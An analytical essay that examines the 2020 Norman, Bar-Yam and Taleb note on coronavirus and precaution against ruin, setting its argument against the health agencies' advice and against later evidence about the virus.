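# The January 2020 coronavirus note by Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb as a test of precaution against ruin

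## What did the January 2020 note say, and what was known that day?

In *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens – Coronavirus: A Note*, a two-page text of 26 January 2020, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Nicholas Taleb called for early cuts in travel and personal contact to slow a new virus from the Chinese city of Wuhan. The disease was not named Covid-19 until February. The three refused to weigh the costs of such cuts against the expected benefits, arguing that a society that keeps accepting small chances of total loss will eventually suffer it. Just over six weeks after the note, the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic.

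The note is unusual evidence about precaution because it is a dated public recommendation, drawn from a general theory of extreme risk, about a danger whose course we now know. The theory applies to any hazard that could spread everywhere and do irreversible harm. People who study advanced AI disagree over whether AI is such a hazard.

### The authors

Norman and Bar-Yam listed their affiliation as the New England Complex Systems Institute, which studies systems made of many interacting parts. Bar-Yam, its founding president, is a physicist with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the University of Waterloo. Taleb and Bar-Yam called Norman an applied systems scientist in *The UK's coronavirus policy may sound scientific. It isn't*, an opinion article from later in the pandemic. Taleb is a former trader best known for *The Black Swan*, a book about rare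 and consequential events. He listed his affiliations as Universa Investments and the engineering school of New York University, where he was a professor of risk engineering.

Universa is a Miami firm that sells investors protection against market crashes. Taleb, who co-wrote the note, advised the firm from outside and managed none of its money, as Segal (2020) reported in *Nassim Taleb and Universa Versus the World*. One of its funds returned 3,612% in March 2020, when share prices plunged, according to Bloomberg News' *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020). BNN Bloomberg reported that rival managers objected to Universa measuring the gain against the premiums it had spent rather than against its assets. Taleb's affiliation is listed under the note's title and does not affect the note's logic, but the firm's clients did make money from the crash that followed.

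### The argument, part by part

Norman and colleagues make their whole argument on the first page. They first report that China had restricted travel for tens of millions of people, that cases had still appeared in many countries, and that there were doubts containment would work. They then class the outbreak as an "extreme fat-tailed process".

A quantity has a fat tail when its rare extreme values are large enough to dominate its average. Wealth has a fat tail because a single billionaire in a full stadium may own more than everybody else there, whereas adding the tallest person alive would barely change the stadium's average height. Epidemics look more like wealth, since most outbreaks die out and a few kill millions. This happens because contagion is a multiplicative risk, in which each harm causes further harms, whereas one car crash does not set off crashes in the next town. Taleb,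 Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, later used the pandemic as their example of such a process and warned against forecasting it with a single number.

The note next states the rule on which everything else in it depends, the "general (non-naive) precautionary principle". Taleb, Norman, Bar-Yam and two co-authors had set it out in a 2014 paper on genetically modified organisms. It is narrower and much stricter than the ordinary precautionary principle, which loosely advises care with new things. Under their version, when a harm can spread through a whole system and end in ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, precaution overrides cost-benefit analysis altogether. The authors say that one person may reasonably run a small risk of ruin over and over, because one life is short in any case, but that humanity may not, because the chance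 of surviving repeated exposures falls towards zero.

They add that the principle applies where risks are "not ergodic", meaning that you can't use the average over many parallel cases to predict what happens to one case over time. A casino can average its results over many customers, but a customer who goes bankrupt can't keep playing.

In the longest part of the note, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb attack what they call "naive empiricism", the habit of treating early measurements, or averages from past epidemics, as if they described the current danger. They argue that such figures mislead in several ways. Past rates of spread are too low a guide because people travel far more than they used to, and China was by then among the most connected countries in the world. Early death rates are too low because deaths come after diagnosis and are reported later still.

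Norman and colleagues also argued that estimates of the reproduction number, or R0, run too low. R0 is the average number of people one case infects where nobody is immune. If it is below one, an outbreak shrinks. At a briefing on 27 January, Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put most estimates for the new virus between 1.5 and 3, against 12 to 18 for measles (CDC, *Transcript of 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Update*, 2020). Norman and colleagues objected that such an average hides "superspreaders", the few people who infect dozens. A small early sample will often contain none of them, so its average comes out low and settles only slowly as cases accumulate.

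The authors write that nearly all uncertainty about the virus makes the problem worse, because these processes are "convex to uncertainty". Nobody knew, for instance, whether people without symptoms could pass the virus on, and if they could, temperature checks at ports would miss them. Not knowing R0 also raises the expected size of the outbreak. The range then before WHO was 1.4 to 2.5. If one case spreads unchecked, the tenth round brings about 29 new infections at an R0 of 1.4, about 800 at the midpoint of 1.95, and about 9,500 at 2.5. Somebody who thinks the two ends equally likely should expect the average of 29 and 9,500, which is close to 4,800, or six times the midpoint figure.

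In the note's boldest sentence, which is about pathogens in general, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb write that with growing transport the world is close to conditions "in which extinction becomes certain", both because diseases spread fast and because increasingly deadly strains come to dominate. They support this with a 2006 paper that Bar-Yam co-wrote on a predator-prey model. They give no date for the transition and no measure of how close it is.

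Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb then reject fatalism, the belief that nothing can be done. They argue that well-chosen extraordinary measures can have very large effects. Because isolating patients, tracing contacts and monitoring people one at a time will break down once infections are numerous, they conclude that governments must act on whole populations. Governments must also constrain movement early, "especially when little is known" about the pathogen. Ignorance is usually a reason to wait for data, but they treat it as a reason to hurry. They grant that reducing mobility will cost something, but argue that failing to do it "will eventually cost everything", whether from this outbreak or a later one.

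### What they asked for, and what they left out

The note contains four recommendations. Governments should temporarily reduce connectivity so that fewer possibly infectious people move about. They should drastically prune contact networks, which means cutting the number of people each person meets. They should do this partly through "collective boundaries" and changes in social behaviour. Communities should monitor themselves.

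The note does not explain collective boundaries, but *What is Being Done, and What Can be Done*, a companion note by Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam from the same institute, does. It proposes treating a neighbourhood, city, district or nation somewhat as a doctor treats a patient: first establish whether it is free of infection, exposed or infected, then isolate it if infected and supply it with food and medical care. A government following this advice could therefore put a boundary around a suburb as well as control its national borders. The January note does not explain community self-monitoring either, and a health minister could have read it as anything from neighbourhood fever checks to a telephone line.

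The note also gives a minister no forecast of cases or deaths, no probability that the virus would spread worldwide, and no estimate of what the measures would cost. Its only guidance on when to start is "the early stages of an outbreak", and its only guidance on when to stop is the word "temporarily". It does not name any borders to close or say how far travel should fall. Its only figure from the outbreak is the "tens of millions" under Chinese restrictions. All five of its references are to works by at least one of the three authors, and none is a study of the new virus.

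The note makes little use of early data, partly by design. Its argument rests on distrust of such data, so a revised estimate of R0 would not refute it. As a result, very little in the note is specific to this virus. It explicitly addresses both "current and potential pandemic outbreaks", and the same page would have applied to the next unfamiliar pathogen if the city named in the first line were changed.

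Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb wrote that humanity has "a very high probability" of surviving any single event of this kind. They feared extinction from repeated exposure to such events, and did not predict that the coronavirus would end humanity. It would therefore be wrong to count humanity's survival in 2020 against them, or to treat the pandemic's millions of deaths as the ruin they had described.

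### The outbreak on 26 January

Taleb and Bar-Yam later recalled that when they first reacted, on 25 January, the virus had reportedly infected fewer than 2,000 people and killed fewer than 60. The note is dated 26 January. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for that day gives 56 deaths and 2,014 confirmed cases, 694 more cases than the day before. The total on 25 January was therefore 1,320 cases, and WHO (2020) had reported 41 deaths by then. The 26 January total included 29 cases outside China, in ten countries, and 26 of those were in people who had been in Wuhan.

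Confirmed cases were known to be only part of the total. Three days earlier, when about 500 cases had been confirmed, researchers at Imperial College London had used a model to estimate that the true number could be as high as 1,700, according to *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), a comment from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute.

Nobody could say how deadly the virus was. The case fatality rate is deaths divided by confirmed cases. For 27 January, the *Epidemiological Update* (2020) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, gives 80 deaths in 2,801 cases, or 2.9%. The infection fatality rate divides the same deaths by all infections, including unconfirmed ones. If there had been ten infections for every confirmed case, it would have been about 0.3%. But the delay between confirmation and death made the count of deaths too low, because some of the 2,801 were still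 to die. The note mentions the delay but not the missed infections. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's agency for infectious disease, found published fatality rates ranging from 4% to 15%. In *Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus, China* (2020), which bears the same date as the note, ECDC judged that inferring severity from these rates was "not meaningful at this stage". Even the 4% was doubtful, because WHO (2020) had calculated it from 17 deaths among 557 cases, which is 3%.

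China was already doing much of what the note recommended. Wuhan had stopped its public transport and closed its airport by 23 January, and a day later similar measures covered at least ten nearby cities and more than 20 million people. ECDC called the scale unprecedented and the effects hard to predict. It expected fewer infected travellers from Wuhan. But it also expected more than 300,000 people to arrive in Europe from Chinese cities in January, and the virus was already in nearly every Chinese province.

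### What the health agencies advised

WHO rated the risk as very high in China and high for the world, and in its report of 26 January it corrected three earlier reports that had wrongly printed the global risk as "moderate". It disagreed with Norman and colleagues about what to do. Two days before the note, WHO (2020) had advised "against the application of any restrictions of international traffic" on the information then available. It recommended screening passengers on departure and, for countries that wanted it, on arrival, but acknowledged that temperature checks could miss people still incubating the disease. Norman and colleagues also doubted temperature checks, but concluded from this that travel should be restricted.

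ECDC's reassurance depended on one of the unknowns that the note had singled out, whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. It considered sustained transmission in Europe unlikely, provided that doctors found cases promptly and applied strict infection control. But it rated further spread in the community as very likely if people with mild or no symptoms could infect others. In a statement since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the British health secretary told Parliament on 27 January that coronaviruses do not usually spread from people without symptoms but that "we cannot be 100% certain". He had ordered officials to trace everyone who had come from Wuhan in the previous fortnight. The same day, Messonnier said her agency had no clear evidence that people could infect others before showing symptoms, although a reporter had just reminded her that China's health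 minister said there was some.

Officials mostly reassured the public. Whitty (2020), England's chief medical officer, wrote in *CMO for England statement on the Wuhan novel coronavirus* that the risk to people in Britain "remains low". CDC also called the immediate risk to Americans low, and advised against non-essential travel to Hubei, the province around Wuhan. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that the US health secretary, Alex Azar, told Americans on 28 January that the virus was potentially a very serious threat to public health but that they should not worry for their own safety. These statements were mostly about the risk to an individual at that moment, and were defensible as such because the United States had five known cases. Norman and colleagues were writing about the later risk to everyone, which a count of current cases does not measure.

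On 30 January, when China had 7,711 confirmed cases, WHO declared an international emergency, its highest alert. According to *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2020), WHO's emergency committee believed that countries could interrupt the spread by finding cases early, isolating them, tracing contacts and encouraging social distancing in proportion to the risk. Norman and colleagues expected these measures, apart from distancing, to fail under mass infection. The committee again recommended no limits on travel or trade. Under the treaty that governs such emergencies, a country that held up international travellers for more than a day had to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. Britain's four chief medical officers raised the national risk level from low to moderate the same day. In *Statement from the 4 UK Chief Medical Officers on novel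 coronavirus*, Whitty, Atherton and colleagues (2020) explained that the risk to individuals had not changed, but that government should plan for all eventualities.

WHO's position on travel softened a little in February. In WHO's *Key considerations for repatriation and quarantine of travellers* (2020) the agency accepted that serious interference with traffic "may have a public health rationale" at the start of containment. When it first called the outbreak a pandemic, more than 100 countries were reporting cases, by the count of the Kenyan newspaper Nation. The main dates, most of them from the chronology that WHO (2020) published that April, are these:

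| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission reports a cluster of pneumonia cases |
| 13 January 2020 | Thailand confirms the first known case outside China |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee fails to agree on declaring an emergency; Wuhan shuts its transport links |
| 24 January | WHO advises against any restriction of international traffic; France reports Europe's first cases |
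| 26 January | Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb date their note |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency and recommends no travel or trade limits |
| 11 February | WHO accepts that travel measures may have a rationale early in containment |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic and speaks of "alarming levels of inaction" |

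## Does the ruin argument support the note's advice?

Norman and colleagues compress their case for early restrictions into a few sentences. Written out in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An outbreak of a new, fast-spreading disease carries some chance, however small, of ending humanity.
2. Such outbreaks will keep coming, and the chance does not shrink quickly from one to the next.
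3. Anyone who keeps running a risk of ruin that does not shrink will eventually meet ruin.
4. No benefit can make up for ruin, so where ruin is possible governments must not trade it off against anything else.
5. Cutting travel and contact early lowers the chance of ruin and brings no comparable danger of its own.
6. Therefore governments should cut travel and contact early in every such outbreak, this one included, without first weighing the cost.

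The note never states that the risk fails to shrink or that the cure is safe, but the conclusion does not follow without both.

### Survival over many exposures

Suppose every outbreak has the same chance, p, of ending humanity, whatever happened in earlier ones. The probability that humanity survives n outbreaks is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance of survival is about 90% after 100 outbreaks, 37% after 1,000, and one in 22,000 after 10,000. For any fixed p above zero, it approaches zero as the number of outbreaks grows.

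The note's rule comes from *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, in which Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) used this result against people who excuse a small danger as a one-off. They argued that if accepting the danger once is reasonable, accepting it again is just as reasonable, and a long enough run of such decisions ends in ruin. They concluded that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

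"Eventually" may be a long time, though. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023) puts the yearly chance of an event as deadly as Covid-19 at 2–3%. If, for illustration, each such event carried a 0.1% chance of extinction, a thousand exposures would take between 33,000 and 50,000 years.

The result also fails if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the first outbreak carries a 1% chance of extinction, the next 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on, the chance of survival is (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0025) × …, which never drops below 98%. In general, the long-run chance of survival stays above zero when all the future risks add up to a finite total, here 2%. If the risks shrink more slowly, as 1%, then 1/2 of 1%, 1/3 of 1%, 1/4 of 1%, and so on, their total grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero, although it is still about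 87% after a million outbreaks.

Vaccines and better surveillance reduce humanity's risk from disease and faster travel increases it, but nobody has measured whether the risk is shrinking overall. Our species' survival for at least 200,000 years is mildly reassuring. From that record, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated that the chance of natural extinction in any year is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The illustrative 0.1% comes to between one in 50,000 and one in 33,000 a year, which is possible under the first limit but unlikely given the second. Norman and colleagues could fairly object that 200,000 years in which people mostly travelled on foot are poor evidence about an age of jet travel. Their argument would then depend heavily on the claim that connectivity has changed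 the odds.

The same arithmetic creates a problem for the note's remedy. Suppose early restrictions cut the risk of ruin in each outbreak tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%. The chance of surviving 1,000 outbreaks rises from 37% to 90%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 is again 37%. A policy that only lowers the risk postpones ruin, so somebody has to decide how much delay justifies the restrictions, which is the kind of trade-off Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb wanted to exclude.

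### Why an average misleads somebody who can go broke

In a hypothetical bet, a gambler wins 99 times in 100. A win adds 10% to everything the gambler owns, and a loss takes all of it. On average the bet multiplies wealth by 1.089 a round, so if 1,000 gamblers each play 100 rounds, their average wealth grows about 5,000-fold. But about 634 of them go bankrupt, and the average is high only because the other 366 are each nearly 14,000 times richer. A gambler who tries to play 1,000 rounds has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing with anything.

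The note's point about non-ergodic risks is that humanity has only one history and cannot offset its own ruin with better outcomes in other possible histories. A policy that looks good on average may therefore still almost surely end in extinction.

Taleb and his co-authors are right so far, but economists have long had a simpler answer to such bets. A fortune of 14,000 stakes is worth less than 14,000 times as much to its owner as one stake, so the bet looks bad without any new theory. Non-ergodicity is a good reason to distrust averages of money or output, but it does not establish that ruin outweighs everything else. That requires a separate claim about value.

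### Can a loss be infinite?

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm on this measure is infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero therefore gives an infinite expected harm. This always outweighs the possible gains, which are finite, so cost-benefit analysis can't help decide which risks of ruin are worth taking.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) found part of this persuasive, writing that it makes sense to treat global risks differently from risks to individuals, such as cancer from power lines. But he also recalled Jon Baron's remark about the precautionary principle in general, that it ignores potential benefits and so is an example of omission bias. Omission bias is the habit of judging harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction.

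Closing the borders carries some chance of leading to extinction, by however odd a route, and so does leaving them open. If any chance of extinction makes an option infinitely bad, both options are infinitely bad and the rule cannot rank them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as "practically of probability zero", on the ground that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But deciding which small probabilities count as zero takes evidence about probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Humanity's future is also finite, even if very long, so extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, and the size of its probability matters again.

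Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from a 2009 paper on climate change, is an economic version of the claim that trade-offs break down. It assumes that terrible outcomes have a fat tail, which persists because limited data can never pin down how widely outcomes vary. It also assumes that further losses reduce welfare by more and more, without limit, as consumption nears zero. Together these assumptions make the expected value of securing one more unit of future consumption infinite, so society should apparently give up almost anything for it. Weitzman did not recommend this. He limited how bad the worst outcome could be, and how much society should give up then depended heavily on where he set the limit.

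Two other economists, William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, replied in 2011 that the infinity came from special assumptions, especially about welfare when consumption is close to zero. Pindyck showed that with a ceiling in place, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. The theorem is still a useful warning that a cost-benefit analysis of catastrophe may depend on a guess about the worst case, but a minister could take that warning seriously and still do the analysis.

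### Was this outbreak an exposure to ruin?

The examples in the 2014 paper show how narrowly Taleb and colleagues drew their rule. It doesn't cover small-scale nuclear power, because an accident would do its damage in one region. They think it does cover genetically modified crops, because these can spread beyond recall. For any risk short of ruin, they allow governments to balance precaution against other considerations.

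The paper gives both pandemics and financial crises as examples of fat-tailed dangers in a connected world. The crash of 2008 did not threaten humanity's survival, so a danger can be global and fat-tailed without being ruinous. The rule applies only if the danger could lead to a loss from which nobody recovers.

It was hard to see how the new coronavirus could cause human extinction. The highest fatality rate estimate circulating on 26 January was 15%. Even if the virus had infected everyone alive and killed 15% of them, more than six billion people would have survived. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of such threats, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everybody, across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

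Biology gives another reason for doubt. A pathogen that depends on crowding has fewer new hosts to infect as hosts die, and it usually disappears before they do. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a count in which disease accounted for only 31 of 833 extinctions of animals and plants, though they think such counts miss many cases. They also explain that a pathogen can still wipe out its host if it survives in another species that tolerates it, if its spread doesn't depend on crowding, or if the host population is already small enough for chance events to eliminate it. The last condition, at least, did not apply to humans, who are numerous and live almost everywhere.

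Norman and colleagues partly concede the point when they give humanity a very high chance of surviving any single event. They argue that the outbreak belonged to a dangerous class, and that nobody can tell at the start which outbreak in that class has arrived. This is a reasonable argument for a standing policy but a weak one for any single use of it. In the earlier example of a thousand outbreaks, each with a 0.1% risk, applying the tenfold cut to just one raises the chance of surviving them all from 36.77% to 36.80%. Norman and colleagues would answer that a policy consists of single uses, and that every government can claim that this one hardly matters. That is true, but a standing policy also does harm with every false alarm, and the ruin argument gives no way to count that harm.

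### What the predator-prey model shows

The claim that rising connectivity makes extinction certain goes back to *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system* (Rauch and Bar-Yam, 2006). The paper simulates hosts and a pathogen on a square grid, though the same rules can describe prey and predators. Each square is empty or holds one host, either healthy or infected. At every step, healthy hosts may breed into neighbouring empty squares, infected hosts may infect healthy neighbours, and some infected hosts die. Infected hosts never breed or recover. Occasionally the pathogen mutates into a strain that spreads a little faster or slower.

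When infection can pass only between neighbours, aggressive strains kill every host within reach and die out with them, while milder strains live on elsewhere. Rauch and Bar-Yam then rewired some links to join distant squares, much as airline routes join distant cities. Aggressive strains could now reach new hosts before killing all those nearby, and they replaced the mild ones. Past a critical share of long-distance links the system collapsed, and the transition was sharp.

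The critical share depended heavily on the settings. Rewiring one link in 10,000 was enough to cause a collapse when hosts bred slowly and the disease killed quickly, but no amount of rewiring caused one when hosts bred fast and the disease killed slowly. Applying the model to people therefore requires knowing which settings they resemble.

The claim also became stronger over time. In the 2006 paper, a collapse reliably drives the pathogen extinct, while the hosts suffer severe losses and only sometimes die out. Rauch and Bar-Yam concluded that humanity might cross the transition without much warning and "suffer large pandemics". In *Transition to extinction*, an essay written ten years later, Bar-Yam (2016) described the whole host population dying at the critical point, but wrote "We don't know" about how near that point is. The 2020 note, with no new measurement, describes humanity as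 close to conditions in which extinction is certain.

The simulation leaves out much of what protects people. Its hosts can't recover, become immune, develop vaccines or stay at home, and Bar-Yam acknowledged that the analysis didn't include how people respond to epidemics. He took the analysis to describe what will happen if people fail to respond well enough. The model's population also collapses because hosts breed too slowly to replace the dead, whereas human generations are far longer than an outbreak.

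The general direction of the result has better support. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, reports that most models predict deadlier strains do better where hosts or pathogens move about more, and that laboratory work with viruses that infect bacteria supports this. But in one of the models in *Are parasites "prudent" in space?*, where hosts recover and can catch the disease again, the distance the parasite travels makes no difference to how harshly it ends up exploiting them. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* also explains that local clustering favours milder strains only once a disease has settled in, and that more virulent strains do well for a time at the advancing edge of an epidemic.

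Travel may protect people against some diseases, because exposure to one strain of flu can give partial immunity to the next. Robin Thompson, an Oxford epidemiologist who proposed this, told The Daily Beast (*Stuck on a plane beside a sick person*) that the protection does not extend to pathogens unlike any seen before. Thompson thought air travel has almost certainly raised the chance of a devastating pandemic from such pathogens.

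The closest natural parallel to the simulated collapse is the loss of frog species. A skin fungus from the Korean peninsula spread around the world through the amphibian trade and, by McCallum and colleagues' figures, wiped out more than 70 species and endangered about 500. Long-distance transport can therefore turn a local disease into a cause of extinction. But the fungus wiped out some species in a large group, and tolerant species helped it outlast its victims by keeping it alive in the water, so this case falls far short of showing that human extinction would be certain.

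### Does the rule choose among measures?

A minister who accepted the argument so far would still need a reason to cut travel and contact instead of, say, spending the money on hospitals. The note's reason is that temporarily reducing connectivity is "the only approach that is robust against misestimations" of the pathogen's properties. This is the most practical idea in the note, and it doesn't depend on any claim about infinity. Keeping people apart works whatever R0 turns out to be and, unlike checking them for fever, whether or not they have symptoms.

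How much to reduce contact between people does depend on R0. To make an outbreak shrink, people must cut their infectious contacts by about 29% if R0 is 1.4 and by 60% if it is 2.5. A 29% cut might mean cancelling large events, while a 60% cut might mean closing much of a city. In the prologue to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) wrote that however uncertain the world is, there is "little, if any, uncertainty about what actions should be taken". For a new virus, that is at best true of whether to reduce contact, and a government must also decide by how much.

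Anyone applying the argument also has to choose between travel restrictions and local measures. *Ending pandemics*, from the authors' own New England Complex Systems Institute, favours community-based care together with travel restrictions or the monitoring of travellers, and observes that travel limits can make up for poor compliance with local measures. This is a sensible judgement about how one measure can substitute for another, but it comes from reasoning about epidemics and cannot be derived from a theorem about ruin.

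The note's advice also doesn't match its argument. If global connectedness threatens extinction, the threat returns when a temporary cut in travel ends, and the logical remedy would be permanently less travel. Clemens and Ginn (2020) examined that remedy in *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics* and predicted that lower international mobility before a pandemic would delay the pathogen's arrival only slightly. The temporary cuts the note recommends are easier to defend than the permanent ones its extinction claim implies.

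### When the cure is also systemic

The most serious objection to the argument is that drastic measures can do systemic harm of their own. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson made this objection while much of the world was shutting down, in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Reasoning About the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2020). He argued that precaution against one catastrophe may bring on another, a problem that philosophers call the precautionary paradox. His example was an immediate ban on all greenhouse gas emissions, which might prevent a climate disaster by wrecking civilisation. He cited a 31% fall in American share prices within a month and warnings of 20% unemployment in the United States as signs that the pandemic response had started something similar.

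Stefánsson thought the virus might kill no more people than seasonal flu, which was badly wrong. His logical point doesn't depend on that estimate, and he said he was criticising the reasoning, not the measures themselves. Norman and colleagues could reply that society can recover from even a severe depression, so it isn't ruin. But by that standard the coronavirus wasn't ruin either, since it could have ended humanity only indirectly, for example through a general collapse after mass death. An argument that counts such indirect routes for the virus must also count them for the shutdown.

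Taleb and colleagues had issued much the same warning in 2014. They called trying to prevent harm "by additional intervention" unjustified and dangerous, because the indirect effects are likely to create the risks that people want to avoid. Even when the threat of ruin is real, they wrote, positive action against it may introduce new systemic risks. They also complained that people often mistake local harm for ruin and then overreact, like a patient who undergoes dangerous surgery for a benign growth. They therefore argued that preventive action should only remove threats and add nothing, an approach they called *via negativa*.

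Travel cuts do, in part, take something away. Grounding a flight removes a connection, and the 2014 paper expressly supports boundaries and barriers that stop shocks from spreading. A ban on flights from one infected city fits that description well, but an order confining a whole country to its homes is harder to fit. Although it removes contacts, it is also a vast, untested, top-down intervention in a tightly connected economy, and the paper's strongest objection is to top-down design in complex systems. The paper's own limit therefore favours narrow, early barriers over the broad, late shutdowns that many governments resorted to in March.

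The rule is also awkward to apply to an outbreak. Taleb and colleagues wrote it for cases where someone proposes something new, such as a modified crop, and must show that it is safe. Nobody proposed the virus, so it is unclear who has the burden of proof. The principle does not specify whether the risky action is continuing normal travel or closing the borders. Airlines would have to prove that flying is safe in the first case, while the burden would fall on Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb in the second.

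### Small for each, large for all

Taleb and Norman made a better argument for early action in an essay called *Ethics of Precaution*. Early in an epidemic, they observed, any one person is unlikely to catch the disease and has more to fear from other ailments or a car accident. People who considered only their own safety would sensibly carry on as usual. But anyone who becomes infected by doing so passes the disease to others, who pass it on again. In an edited extract in *COVID-19*, Taleb and Norman (2020) concluded that individuals must "panic", meaning respond more strongly than their own risk warrants. Individuals are eventually in danger too, since a young, healthy person with a routine emergency may find the hospital full.

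The early numbers support the note's advice. One unchecked infection can grow into thousands within ten rounds of transmission, so a person who avoids infection protects many others as well. Economists call a harm that falls on others an externality, and have long accepted it as a reason for governments to step in. This argument also applies to diseases that could never threaten extinction. It doesn't settle how much each person should give up, which depends on how many infections the sacrifice prevents and how great a burden it is.

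## Which of the note's claims about the virus held up?

WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, or about one person in 350. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from earlier years, so the figure includes people who died because they could not get hospital care as well as people killed by the virus. Governments reported only 7.0 million Covid-19 deaths over the same period. Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021 and fell to 3.3 million in 2023. These estimates are rough, because only about a third of countries have mortality data that meet WHO's standard for high quality, according to the report's press release (WHO, 2026).

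Norman and colleagues were right to be alarmed. Their specific claims about the virus have a more mixed record:

| Claim in the note | January 2020 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's restrictions may not contain the virus | 29 confirmed cases in ten other countries | More than 100 countries by 11 March | Right about the world, wrong about China in 2020 |
| Estimates of R0 are too low | 1.4–2.5 or 2–3 | 3–6, or higher | Right, but probably for another reason |
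| Superspreading makes R0 hard to measure | No data | Most cases infect nobody and a few infect dozens | Right in kind, overstated in degree |
| People without symptoms may spread the virus | Unknown | They do | A well-chosen worry |
| Fatality rates are too low | About 3% of confirmed cases | 5.5% of China's confirmed cases, but about 1% of infections | Half right |
| Ever deadlier strains take over | No variants yet | Alpha and Delta were deadlier, Omicron milder | Not borne out |
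| Nearly all uncertainty makes things worse | No test | True of early growth, false of the fatality rate | Overstated |
| Epidemics are extremely fat-tailed | No estimate | Tail exponent of 0.6–0.7, disputed | Plausible, unproven |

### Escape from China

The virus had left China in far more travellers than anybody had found. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson led the Imperial College London team that estimated the number of cases in Wuhan. His evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), describes the method. The team divided the number of cases detected abroad by the chance that an infected person in Wuhan would have caught an international flight. Three cases abroad implied about 1,700 in Wuhan by 12 January, with a range of 400 to 4,500. Seven implied about 4,000 by 18 January. China later counted 6,174 people whose symptoms had begun by 20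 January.

Norman and colleagues doubted that China's restrictions would contain the virus or that temperature checks at ports would detect it, and they were right on both points. In late February, researchers estimated that two-thirds of the cases exported from Wuhan had gone undetected. That estimate was optimistic because it assumed that Singapore's border checks had missed nobody.

The restrictions worked much better inside China than those doubts implied. By 21 July 2020 the country had recorded 83,707 cases with symptoms, and although the true number was many times larger, most of the population had not been exposed to the virus. The measures came too late to protect other countries, but they stopped the epidemic in China for the time being.

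### How fast it spread

On 23 January Ferguson's team told the British government and WHO that R0 was most likely between 2 and 3, somewhat above WHO's own range. Later figures were higher. *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed* (Wong and Collins, 2020) used an R0 of about 3 to 6, and *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions* (Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve, 2023) cites a revision to between 4.7 and 11.4. R0 depends on how people live as well as on the virus, so no single figure is correct everywhere, but the January estimates were too low.

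Norman and colleagues wrote that estimates of how many people each case infects were "biased downwards" because of superspreaders, whom a small early sample is likely to miss. Suppose that 99 people in every 100 infect one other person each and the hundredth infects 101, so the true average is 2. A sample of 20 cases has an 82% chance of containing no superspreader and giving an estimate of 1, which would suggest the outbreak could barely sustain itself. In the other 18% of samples, the estimate is 6 or more. These errors cancel out over all possible samples, so "biased downwards" is wrong in the strict statistical sense. But most samples give an estimate that is too low, so a minister with only one sample would probably underestimate the spread.

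But Ferguson's team calculated R0 from the estimated size of the Wuhan outbreak, not from counts of whom each patient infected. It assumed that the virus had entered the human population in early December and that an average of 6.7 or 8.4 days passed between one infection and the next. The estimate of the outbreak's size left out people with mild or no symptoms. A larger outbreak over the same period would mean faster spread, so missed infections are a likelier cause of the low R0 than missed superspreaders.

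### Superspreading

Norman and colleagues' claim that people differ enormously in how many others they infect held up better. Epidemiologists describe this variation with a dispersion parameter, k, which is smaller when the numbers are more unequal. If R0 is 3 and everybody is equally infectious, chance alone leaves about 5% of cases infecting nobody. At a k of 0.6 that share is 34%, and at 0.1 it is 71%. Published estimates for this virus run from about 0.1 to 0.6. In *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2 in the USA*, Pozderac and Skinner (2021) used differences in early growth between parts of the population to infer that the most infectious 10% of people caused over 81% of new cases.

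Norman and colleagues also described R0 as the average of a fat-tailed variable. Wong and Collins tested this on 60 superspreading events in which one person had infected more than six others. They estimated the tail exponent, which measures how quickly large values become rare. With an exponent of 1, events twice as large are half as common, and with an exponent of 2 they are a quarter as common. Their estimate was between 1 and 2. A distribution in that range has a finite average but infinite variance, so the average of a sample approaches the true average very slowly as the sample grows, much as Norman and colleagues had said.

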